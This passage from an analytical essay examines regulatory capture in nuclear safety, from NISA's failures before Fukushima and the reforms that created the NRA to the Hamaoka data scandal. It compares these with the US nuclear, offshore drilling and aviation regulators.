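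In March 2008, TEPCO sent an interim report on Unit 5 that assumed shaking of 600 gal. NISA accepted it, although TEPCO had confirmed the safety of only the reactor building and seven of many important pieces of equipment. TEPCO's equally limited reports on the other units followed in 2009. The final reports were due in June 2009, but TEPCO internally postponed them to January 2016. Its early calculations had shown that many parts needed strengthening, but by March 2011 it had strengthened nothing in Units 1 to 3. NISA also knew that the work was necessary, but it treated the re-check as the operators' own affair and accepted the delay without comment.

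Weak legal powers explain part of this. American regulators can require an old plant to meet a new standard, which is called a backfit. Japan had the "backcheck" instead, a term coined, according to NAIIC's glossary, to suit the relationship between Japanese regulators and operators. NISA asked operators only to check. But even without the power to order a backfit, it could have set a deadline, asked why TEPCO had missed it or published how little of the work was finished. Its failure to do so looks more like deference, although NISA, as part of METI, also had a reason to avoid drawing attention to reactors that might have to close for repairs.

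NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The other three inquiries found no evidence of critical earthquake damage and blamed the tsunami. NISA was at fault for accepting the delay in the re-checks whichever account is right, because it did so before anyone knew what would fail.

### NISA knew what a high wave would do

In July 2002 a government earthquake committee forecast that an earthquake capable of producing a large tsunami could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The forecast was disputed from the start. That August, according to the science ministry, MEXT (2026), someone wrote to the committee's chair arguing that the forecast was far less certain than those for other regions, that the committee should say so, and that feeding the result straight into maps of earthquake risk would be dangerous. The chair replied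 within two weeks that the committee recognised the problem.

In 2006 NISA and TEPCO agreed that a wave above the plant's ground level would cut all power, and that a somewhat lower one could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. According to NAIIC, they also knew they had no good grounds for calling a wave above ground level sufficiently unlikely. Lukner and Sakaki, citing the private inquiry, report that a TEPCO department presented a simulation that year of a larger tsunami than the company had assumed, and that senior managers dismissed it as "academic". In 2008 TEPCO calculated from the 2002 forecast that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but it did not give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

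NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off protective work and gave it no specific instructions. It reviewed tsunami risk in private and kept no records, so outside experts could not object. It estimated wave heights with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which utilities had helped to write, and never examined whether the method was sound. TEPCO used probability inconsistently. It cited a low estimated frequency of large tsunamis as a reason to do nothing, but argued that probabilistic assessment was too uncertain to use when regulators might have based requirements on it.

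The best defence of both parties is that the science was uncertain. A reasonable official in 2002 could have decided that one contested forecast didn't justify ordering a sea wall. By 2006, though, NISA knew that a flood could disable every safeguard at once, and cheaper precautions were available. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the tsunami, and Units 5 and 6 avoided core damage.

NISA accepted the industry's view partly because it depended on TEPCO for calculations and on the industry for a method, which is the dependence McCarty's model describes. That model does not explain the missing records. Keeping reviews secret protected the utilities from critics and NISA from having to explain what it had approved.

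### A US security order that NISA kept to itself

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. Section B.5.b of the order, issued in February 2002, required every plant to hold equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell Japanese utilities about them. NAIIC concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had told TEPCO and TEPCO had acted. TEPCO's own inquiry made a similar point in the company's defence.

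This failure is the hardest to attribute to industry influence, because the utilities could hardly have lobbied against an order that NISA had not told them about. The material was sensitive for security reasons, so NISA would have had to work out which parts it could share. NAIIC also described a wider reluctance to learn from abroad. The safety myth may have contributed, since officials who thought a total loss of power impossible had little reason to hurry, but secrecy and insularity are enough to explain the decision.

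### Pressure from other parts of government

A dispute over emergency planning shows that pressure on the regulators also came from inside the state. In 2006 the NSC began revising its guidelines for protecting residents to bring them into line with international standards. NISA objected. According to the Japanese text of NAIIC's report, it feared that the change would worry residents and so harm its own ministry's plan to burn plutonium-based fuel in ordinary reactors. The NSC failed to explain well enough how the revision would protect people, and in effect dropped the new standards.

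After an earthquake damaged a nuclear plant in Niigata in 2007, NISA tried to plan for an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening at the same time, though it thought the combination very unlikely. Other government bodies and some of the towns and prefectures that hosted reactors objected to the burden, and NISA had not resolved their objections by 2011. In this case the regulator was too weak to overcome resistance from national and local government, rather than from the industry it regulated.

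### Four inquiries and two explanations

NAIIC concluded that the regulators and the companies they regulated had swapped roles. TEPCO had used its superior information and close ties with METI to press regulators to postpone or soften rules, until supervision of nuclear safety collapsed. The Japanese text calls the regulators the utilities' *toriko*, or captives, and the English summary uses the term "regulatory capture". NAIIC called the accident man-made and blamed organisations and the legal system more than individuals.

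The government's own committee gave a milder account. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet set it up in 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, an expert on accidents, and it interviewed almost 800 people in private, with no power to compel them. It found that both operators and officials believed the safety myth. But, as Lukner and Sakaki point out, it did not ask where the myth came from or discuss the close ties between agencies and utilities. A few passages suggest it thought the regulators' main problem was a lack of staff, technical knowledge and authority over the operators. Even so, it recommended separating the regulator from the promotion of nuclear power.

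The private inquiry interviewed more than 300 people, though TEPCO's top executives refused to take part. It also called the disaster man-made and emphasised the history of the safety myth and the regulators' lack of resources. Only TEPCO's inquiry held that nobody could have anticipated the tsunami. It pointed out that the company's safety measures had all passed government inspections, so the regulator's leniency helped the company defend itself. After public criticism, TEPCO withdrew many of these claims in late 2012 and early 2013.

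The agreement between the first three inquiries is useful evidence, but the inquiries were not fully independent of each other. Kurokawa led the private inquiry before moving to NAIIC, and the private inquiry took much of its technical account from the government committee's interim report. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed while Japan built its reactors, pushed for a parliamentary inquiry partly because it feared that Kan's committee would blame past governments. NAIIC had the strongest powers to obtain documents, which is a good reason to prefer its account of what regulators and utilities told each other.

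NAIIC's explanation and the government committee's are more compatible than they look. NAIIC wrote in its English summary that lack of expertise "resulted in 'regulatory capture'". More engineers would probably have helped NISA with the tsunami method and the seismic re-checks. They would have made less difference to the blackout decision, where officials had the contrary evidence and asked the utilities to argue against it.

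### Was it Japanese culture?

In his preface to the English summary, Kurokawa went further. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to conventions of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. Within days, the commentator Nobuo Ikeda questioned the passage in his piece *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* (2012).

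The evidence NAIIC collected does not fit the cultural explanation well. TEPCO and the other utilities spent years resisting their regulators rather than obeying them. Japanese researchers repeatedly warned that a tsunami could be larger than had been assumed for the plant, as did some of TEPCO's own engineers. During the accident, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, ignored orders from headquarters, and the private inquiry praised him for it. Japanese culture also cannot explain why American bank regulators, in the cases Kwak describes, adopted the assumptions of the firms they supervised. If any Japanese official would have acted the same way, it is hard to see why NAIIC recommended a new regulator with new rules.

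Kurokawa's Japanese preface also blames a shared mindset, but more precisely ties it to nearly 50 years of one-party rule, the hiring of graduates in yearly batches, promotion by seniority and lifetime employment. He argued that officials who spend their whole careers in one ministry learn to follow precedent and protect the organisation, and came to put this above protecting the public. This version explains more because it shows who had a reason to stay quiet and what might change that. A parliament can decide which ministry a regulator belongs to and where its staff may work next, but it cannot change a national character by law. In 2012 the Diet took nuclear regulation out of METI.

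## Did the reforms after Fukushima make Japan's regulator independent?

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. Five commissioners, including the chair, make its decisions, and a secretariat of about 1,000 civil servants carries out reviews and inspections. The NRA sits under the Ministry of the Environment, but no minister can supervise its safety decisions.

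Katsuta and Suzuki (2017), in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, trace this design to the findings of the accident inquiries. Tadahiro Katsuta sat on one of the NRA's advisory committees, and Tatsujiro Suzuki had been vice chair of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. Most parts of the design address a particular fault in the old one.

| Feature of the NRA | Fault it was meant to cure |
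|---|---|
| Legal power to decide without supervision by a ministry | NISA belonged to METI, which promoted nuclear power |
| One body for all safety regulation | NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had no clear division of work |
| Commissioners who need the Diet's consent and declare industry donations | Career officials on short postings ran NISA |
| Public meetings, streamed live, with published minutes | NISA reviewed tsunami risk in private and kept no records |
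| Power to apply new standards to old plants | NISA could only ask utilities to re-check their plants |
| Binding rules on severe accidents | Utilities chose their own measures |
| The no-return rule | Officials expected to go back to METI |

Katsuta and Suzuki also list a three-year bar on people who have worked for nuclear businesses. For commissioners, this bar came from guidelines the government issued in 2012, not from the Act that created the NRA, so a later government could drop it without the Diet's approval.

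The regulator's new power over existing plants was the change that affected utilities most. All of Japan's surviving reactors had shut down after the accident, and none could restart until the NRA had checked it against standards that took effect in July 2013. Utilities had to build tsunami barriers, prepare for core damage and look for faults that had moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. They also had to build a backup control room at least 100 metres from the main building, in case of a terrorist attack. The Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years.

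The no-return rule bars NRA staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear power. During the NRA's first five years, the Act allowed exceptions for compelling reasons based on an official's wishes and abilities. The NRA also applies the rule only to the offices that handle nuclear promotion, so officials may still return to other parts of METI, and this gap has no end date. The rule does not limit how many of the NRA's senior staff come from METI.

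### Reactors approved, restarted and refused

By the end of March 2025, utilities had applied for reviews of 27 reactors at 16 sites, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025). Of these, 14 had returned to commercial operation and three others had passed the main review but not restarted. The NRA approved an eighteenth reactor, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, in July 2025. TEPCO started Unit 6 at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in January 2026, bringing the number of restarts to 15. Not all of these run at the same time, and 11 were operating in September 2026, as ABC News (2026) reported in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident.

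The NRA has refused one application. In November 2024 it turned down Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, because the owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, could not rule out that a fault on the site was connected to a fracture zone directly beneath the reactor building. The company had applied nine years earlier. The review stopped for long periods after NRA staff noticed in 2020 that the company had rewritten descriptions in its drilling records.

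Other reviews have been slow too. The review of Tomari 3 took twelve years, and the NRA had been reviewing Hamaoka 4, in central Japan, for almost as long when it suspended that review in December 2025. Katsuta and Suzuki cite a survey by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that put the total cost of meeting the standards at about $33 billion by July 2016. Utilities decided to close six older or smaller reactors because upgrading them would not be profitable.

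The NRA refused only one of 27 applications, but this is weak evidence of leniency because utilities did not apply for reactors they had little hope of restarting, and the NRA usually sent applicants back to do more work instead of rejecting them. Kyushu Electric applied to restart its Sendai plant on the assumption that the ground would shake at up to 540 gal. The NRA approved the application only after the company raised the figure to 620 gal, a change that a regulator sharing the industry's view would have had no reason to request.

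### The case that the NRA resisted capture

The political scientist Florentine Koppenborg argues in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023) that the NRA resisted capture, and that a fairly small administrative reform changed Japan's nuclear politics. In Koppenborg's account, independent regulation raised the utilities' costs directly through safety upgrades. It also raised them indirectly, because the NRA widened the zones in which local governments must plan for a nuclear emergency, so more communities had a stake in each restart and more residents went to court. As costs rose, the companies and ministries that had promoted nuclear power together began to disagree.

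This argument is stronger because the government wanted restarts and had large majorities for most of this time, but did not get them at the speed it wanted. The pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party returned to power three months after the NRA opened. In its 2014 energy plan, the government called nuclear power "an important base-load power source", and in 2015 METI projected that reactors would supply 20–22% of electricity in 2030. They supplied less than a tenth in fiscal year 2023.

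Some decisions are better evidence, because they went against a particular operator. In 2015 the NRA questioned whether the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state body, was fit to run the Monju prototype reactor after repeated safety lapses, and the government decided the next year to close it. In 2019 the NRA refused to extend the deadline for utilities to finish their anti-terrorism facilities, and Kyushu Electric had to shut down Sendai 1 in March 2020 after missing it. From April 2021 to December 2023 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, because of security failures.

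Courts and local governments, as well as the NRA, slowed the restarts. By January 2017 the NRA had approved ten reactors, but only five had restarted, and a court had stopped two of those at residents' request. Utilities also wait for local governments to agree to a restart, though no law requires this. Koppenborg counts the lawsuits as an indirect result of the reform, which is plausible, but many people would have sued after Fukushima no matter who the regulator was.

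### Doubts about its independence

Katsuta and Suzuki agree that independence and transparency improved significantly, but they doubt that this will last. Their first worry is that nobody outside the NRA regularly checks it. Its two expert committees advise only when the NRA asks. In 2025, a working team for Ibaraki Prefecture, which hosts the Tokai 2 reactor, looked at who evaluates the NRA and found these committees and occasional reviews by the IAEA.

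Katsuta and Suzuki also describe political pressure short of direct orders. The NRA's chair has to report to a Diet committee on why restarts are taking so long, and in 2016 the government changed its subsidies to favour towns that had allowed a restart. Katsuta and Suzuki also dispute the government's claim that Japan's standards are the strictest in the world. They say Japan had only caught up, since European plants already had filtered vents and American plants had portable power supplies. The NRA does not judge evacuation plans, which it leaves to local and national government.

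Kazuto Suzuki makes nearly the opposite complaint in his conclusion to a review of the accident, *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. He argues that the NRA confused independence with isolation. It sets the utilities "homework", marks it and declares the plant safe. A utility that has passed sees no reason to do more, and has no good way to suggest a better method. If the NRA misses a hazard, nobody else is looking for it, and the public comes to believe a new safety myth. George Apostolakis, a former US nuclear commissioner, told the review that the NRA had isolated itself to show that it was independent.

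The NRA's first chair, Shunichi Tanaka, defended open meetings to the same review, saying that the public would become suspicious of closed talks and that operators could not say anything peculiar in an open meeting. Open meetings have a drawback of the kind McCarty's model predicts for tough regulators, since a company will not readily admit a weakness on a live stream. But it is hard to see what else a new regulator could have done in 2012, when the evidence from private dealings between NISA and the utilities had just come out.

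The NRA does not seem to have always followed its rule. Suzuki cites press reports from 2020 that commissioners and secretariat officials had met privately to settle their approach to volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before discussing it in public.

### A change of commissioners in 2014

Two of the first commissioners, Kunihiko Shimazaki and Kenzo Oshima, finished their terms in September 2014. Shimazaki, a seismologist, had led the earthquake reviews, and pro-nuclear politicians had criticised him as too strict. Oshima was a former diplomat who had served on NAIIC. One of their replacements was Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had been a director of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, until 2012 and had received money from a foundation linked to TEPCO. When critics pointed to the 2012 guidelines on industry ties, the government said it was not applying them.

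This reduced the NRA's formal independence, and the government needed only a statement to do it. The effect on decisions is harder to find. Tanaka was a commissioner when the NRA refused to extend the anti-terrorism deadline in 2019. The second new commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, led the earthquake and geology reviews for ten years, including most of the Tsuruga 2 review. He was also the only commissioner to vote against the largest change to the NRA's own rules.

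### How the 40-year limit left the safety law

In 2012, legislators put the 40-year limit in the Reactor Regulation Act, which the NRA enforces. They described extensions as highly exceptional, but the NRA granted one after another. The utilities wanted still more operating time, and their technical body, the Atomic Energy Association, asked the NRA not to count the years that reactors had spent shut down after Fukushima toward the limit. In July 2020 the commissioners replied that equipment can age during a shutdown and that reviewers would have to assess it item by item. They added that how long Japan should use a reactor was a question of energy policy, on which the NRA would not give an opinion.

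That second statement mattered in 2022, when the government decided to let reactors run longer. Mitsuta (2026), in slides for the campaign group FoE Japan called *劣化する原子力規制* ("Nuclear regulation in decline"), argues that the NRA's new chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, took it out of context to justify giving up the limit. The slides also mention that the NRA's secretariat had met METI's energy agency beforehand. In December 2022, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear research group, published leaked documents about these meetings. Officials from the secretariat and the agency had met at least seven times from July, before the commissioners took up the question in public in October.

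At the time, the NRA had to disclose its meetings with utilities but not those with ministries. It has since extended the rule to meetings with the offices that promote nuclear power. Some contact was unavoidable because the NRA and METI had to amend related laws. The problem was that the secretariat was working on the consequences of METI's plan before the commissioners had decided whether to object to it.

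The commissioners, who usually decide unanimously, approved the new system by four to one on 13 February 2023. Ishiwatari objected that the change was not based on any new scientific or technical finding and would not make reactors safer. Two of the four who voted in favour complained that they had been rushed to meet the government's legislative timetable. The Diet then moved the limit into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers, and allowed reactors to run beyond 60 years by not counting certain periods of shutdown.

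There is a respectable case for the new system, because a fixed age limit is a crude safety rule. Since June 2025 utilities have needed the NRA's approval for a plan to manage ageing once a reactor is 30 years old, and again at least every ten years. This gives the NRA an earlier and more frequent check than the old law did, and it can still stop a reactor that fails the check. But the NRA lost a fixed limit that no minister could waive, and it gave this up on the government's schedule. The evidence shows that the NRA was less independent of the government in practice than its statute suggests, but none of it shows that the utilities captured the commissioners.

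### Staff from METI and from the utilities

In July 2022, the month the private meetings began, officials who had started their careers at METI held all three of the secretariat's top posts for the first time. Critics saw this as a sign that METI was taking over. A more ordinary explanation is that the NRA inherited most of its first staff from NISA and the Japanese civil service promotes largely by seniority, so the people ready for the top jobs ten years later had come from METI. The no-return rule may even have made them more independent, since officials who cannot go back have more reason to care about the NRA's reputation. But the rule does not address cultural capture, which in Kwak's account is about whom officials already know and how they learned to think.

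Staff on loan to the regulator from private companies are a newer concern. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reports that their number has risen significantly since 2012. Some work in the departments that review and license reactors, and others in the regional offices beside the plants. Mitsuta's slides reproduce CNIC's list, which adds up to 41 people, or about 4% of the staff. Seventeen came from power companies and their subsidiaries, including five from TEPCO. The others came mainly from reactor makers, such as Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and from engineering and construction firms.

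Government rules forbid secondees to do work related to their own company or to hold a post in which they could grant it a licence. Some of the postings on the list seem hard to reconcile with these rules. One person from Japan Atomic Power Company worked in the division that reviews earthquake and tsunami risk, which had handled the company's Tsuruga 2 reactor. An employee of a Chubu Electric subsidiary worked at the NRA's Hamaoka office, which oversees Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant.

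Neither group has shown that a secondee changed a decision, and CNIC accepts that secondees' share of staff is not particularly high. The NRA also needs people who know how plants work. But a secondee still has an employer in the industry and expects to go back to it. Japan's lawmakers wrote the no-return rule to address the same danger with staff from METI, but they wrote no equivalent for people on loan from a utility.

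### The Hamaoka earthquake data

The Hamaoka plant stands about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. To restart Units 3 and 4, Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking that might occur at the site. A higher estimate would have meant more strengthening work and a later restart.

The company told the NRA that for each case it had simulated 20 earthquakes under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as representative. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers later found that staff had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Any wave can pass the test this way, however weak it is. Of the 225 assessments that the committee suspected, at least 208 involved improper practices,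 including false explanations and concealment.

The manipulation had begun by 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021. The committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation, but found that top managers had harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review.

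The NRA did not notice the manipulation, and in September 2023 it broadly accepted Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal, more than four times what engineers had allowed for at the oldest Fukushima reactors. In February 2025 someone reported the manipulation through a legal channel for whistleblowers. The NRA interviewed the informant and questioned Chubu Electric several times from May, and the company admitted the misconduct on 18 December. The NRA kept these meetings out of its public record to protect the informant and the investigation, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (Jiji Press, 2026).

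From then on the regulator acted firmly. It stopped the review in December, and in January 2026 it ordered the company to report in full and sent inspectors to its headquarters. In September the company's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew both applications. In November the company announced action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). METI had handled an earlier tip differently. After an engineer reported in 2000 that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, officials let TEPCO learn the engineer's name, and the public did not hear of the case for two years.

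Hamaoka is weak evidence of capture, since an official who sympathised with Chubu Electric is unlikely to have pursued the tip for ten months. It does show that the NRA depends on the companies for information. Reviewers saw only the 20 simulations that the company chose to show them. To catch the trick, they would have needed every simulation the company had run, or the means to run their own. Mitsuta gives a second example, in which plaintiffs suing over old reactors say that the NRA assessed the ageing of the reactor vessel at Takahama 1 without checking the original data.

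It is also unclear whether other utilities have done the same. Yamanaka thought Chubu Electric had acted with malicious intent, but said the NRA would not check all the other plants for the time being. Nobody has produced evidence of similar manipulation elsewhere. But the NRA had not suspected Chubu Electric before the tip either, so its lack of suspicion about the others is not very reassuring. The NRA has said it will consider changing how it conducts reviews.

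### What the IAEA's reviewers could see

Three weeks after Chubu Electric's disclosure, the IAEA sent a team to review the NRA. Eighteen experts from 17 countries worked in Japan with five IAEA staff from 26 January to 6 February 2026. The NRA had asked for the review and spent most of the previous year answering the IAEA's questions about how far it met international standards. The team read those answers, interviewed staff and watched inspections.

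The IAEA review team found clear leadership, a focus on safety and transparent decisions, according to the March 2026 annual report of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), *原子力規制委員会の取組*. Japan's delegation told the IAEA's board that the team had observed "a highly independent regulator" (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna). The first such review of the NRA, in 2016, also praised its independence and transparency but called for better inspections (Claims Journal, 2016). The NRA then moved towards the American system, in which inspectors may enter a plant at any time.

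The 2026 team advised the NRA to match its effort more consistently to the size of each risk, and to plan several years ahead so that it keeps the expertise it needs for independent decisions. Both recommendations are sensible, and the industry also welcomes the first. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) reported that a committee had cited the IAEA's advice in support of proposals to streamline regulation, including longer gaps between periodic inspections. The committee wanted the NRA to move on from restoring public trust and become an efficient administrative body.

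In a review of this kind, foreign regulators are good at finding gaps in laws, procedures, staffing and training, and they can recognise a bad inspection when they watch one. They are much less able to detect influence, because the regulator invites them, describes itself to them and knows when they are coming. In two weeks they cannot reconstruct what officials said to METI in an unrecorded meeting, or determine how a decision would have gone without government pressure. They could not have found the Hamaoka manipulation, which the NRA itself had missed during years of review.

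An IAEA review can miss serious problems. In 2007 an IAEA team judged NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency, though it suggested that Japan make the separation clearer in law. By then NISA was already letting TEPCO put off protection against tsunamis.

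## Does reorganising a regulator free it from industry influence?

The United States separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power almost forty years before Japan did. In 2010, for similar reasons, it broke up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. It has tried a different remedy in aviation, where the manufacturer's staff were doing part of the regulator's work.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

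From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In 1956 its chair told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although the AEC was still reviewing it. The AEC then granted the construction permit, even though its expert advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, without releasing radiation. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) tells this history from a pro-nuclear standpoint but still calls the AEC's double role a problem. By 1970 utilities were pressing the AEC to license reactors faster, while critics wanted stricter rules.

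In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. The AEC's two successors opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and an energy research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission, which examined the NRC as well as the plant. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

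The commission had specific evidence for this. NRC staff could label a safety problem "generic", meaning it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the NRC's expert advisers asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. Staff called this a generic issue, and the reactor got its licence two years later with it unresolved. The NRC had also considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but opposition from an industry association delayed them. During the accident, operators could not see the full range of core temperatures, which added to their confusion. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's main inspector had completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

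Only the delay over instruments points directly to industry pressure. An agency with too few inspectors might have relied on a utility's paperwork even if nobody had lobbied it. But the Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* also traces the failure to take preventive steps to a shared belief that plants were safe enough, which became a conviction after years without harm to the public. This belief resembles Japan's safety myth, and a law that moves an office from one agency to another does not change what its staff believe.

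The accident changed the NRC's conduct more visibly than the split had. Afterwards, the NRC stationed two inspectors at every plant, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. The split may still have helped, because an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power would have had more reason to resist these changes.

The industry could also influence the NRC through Congress. In 1994 several utilities paid for a study that found inspectors were demanding more than the rules required. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk and on plants' measured performance. The NRC, which said it was already working on this, consulted the industry and adopted a new system for grading plants in 2000.

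The episode shows that a regulator can leave the ministry that promotes its industry and still depend on politicians who listen to that industry. But it would be too simple to call this capture. Congress's auditors had complained in 1997 that the NRC was tolerating declining safety at some plants, and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, praised the new system.

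### Breaking up the offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982 within the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. Its record was poor even before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. According to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), the department's inspector general found that employees had routinely accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from the companies they regulated. When a consultant warned that the device meant to stop a blowout might not work in deep water, the MMS required no changes.

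In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, saying its missions conflicted. By late 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety and environmental enforcement, and a separate office collected the revenue.

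The department has since reversed half of this reform. On 10 July 2026 Salazar's successor Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives three main reasons: reviews of the disaster had blamed companies' operational failures more than the MMS's structure, stricter safety rules written since 2010 would stay in force, and two bureaus with overlapping staff duplicated management and computer systems. The revenue office stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

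The argument about causes is weaker than it looks, because although companies' failures did cause the blowout, a safety regulator exists to catch such failures. The order also keeps royalty collection separate from safety inspection, but this matters less than separating leasing from inspection. Officials who collect royalties have some interest in more drilling, but promoting drilling is the main job of officials who lease the seabed, and they now share a director with the inspectors. The order says the merger will help to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

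Opponents object on similar grounds. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, cites an independent commission that found dangerous conflicts of interest in the old arrangement. Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced he was moving to the oilfield services company Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). It is too early to tell whether safety has worsened. The order requires the agency's director to report on its safety and inspection programme within a year.

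### Carrigan's case against blaming the dual mandate

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan doubts that splitting agencies addresses the real cause of such failures. He examines three regulators that critics faulted for having competing missions: the MMS, the Federal Reserve before the financial crisis, and Japan's NISA.

His statistical evidence partly supports the critics. Using the White House's ratings of federal programmes, he found that regulators that also had other missions performed worse on average than those that only regulated. But governments do not assign missions at random. An agency may have several missions because its field is hard to divide, and such an agency might perform badly under any structure.

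According to his study of the MMS, the staff who collected revenue worked largely apart from those who regulated drilling, so the wish for royalties is a poor explanation for weak safety rules. The agency favoured production mainly because Congress and successive presidents wanted more domestic oil. Middlebury's *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's blog post, reaches the same view from an interview with the former head of the MMS's Gulf office. The agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected when it sped up permits. If so, the new safety bureau faced the same pressure after 2011, because it answered to the same politicians.

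Carrigan also describes a drawback of separation. An agency with one mission has clearer goals, but agencies that divide related work must coordinate with each other. Leasing officials, for example, need to know what inspectors have learned about an operator. He concludes that keeping the missions together is sometimes better.

The evidence from Japan supports part of this argument. A dual mandate helps to explain why NISA resisted better emergency planning. It cannot explain why the Nuclear Safety Commission asked for a case against blackout rules, because the commission was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A dual mandate is therefore best seen as one source of pressure among several, and removing it helps more where it is the strongest source.

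### When Boeing's staff worked for the regulator

Aviation is a useful test because Congress had already dealt with the regulator's dual mandate. In 1996, after a fatal airliner crash, it removed most of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote air travel. But the FAA still relied on manufacturers for much of its work. It had too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorised Boeing employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and made decisions about their careers.

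The FAA left Boeing to do much of the safety assessment of new flight-control software on the 737 MAX. A faulty reading from a single sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down. This happened in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA faced conflicts of interest.

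Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. For critical systems and unusual design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates any findings. These changes address the actual fault, whereas moving the FAA to another department would have left Boeing's employees checking the same software under the same managers.

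The FAA has since given Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual newly built aircraft is safe to fly. These differ from type certificates, which approve an aircraft's design. According to Aero Corner's timeline in *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX* (2026), the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA capped production of the MAX.

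In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the two alternating weeks (FAA 2025). In July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data that showed consistent production quality (FAA 2026). According to Airways, this does not let Boeing approve the designs again. Before approving the design of the smaller MAX-7 in August, the FAA did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts (FAA 2026).

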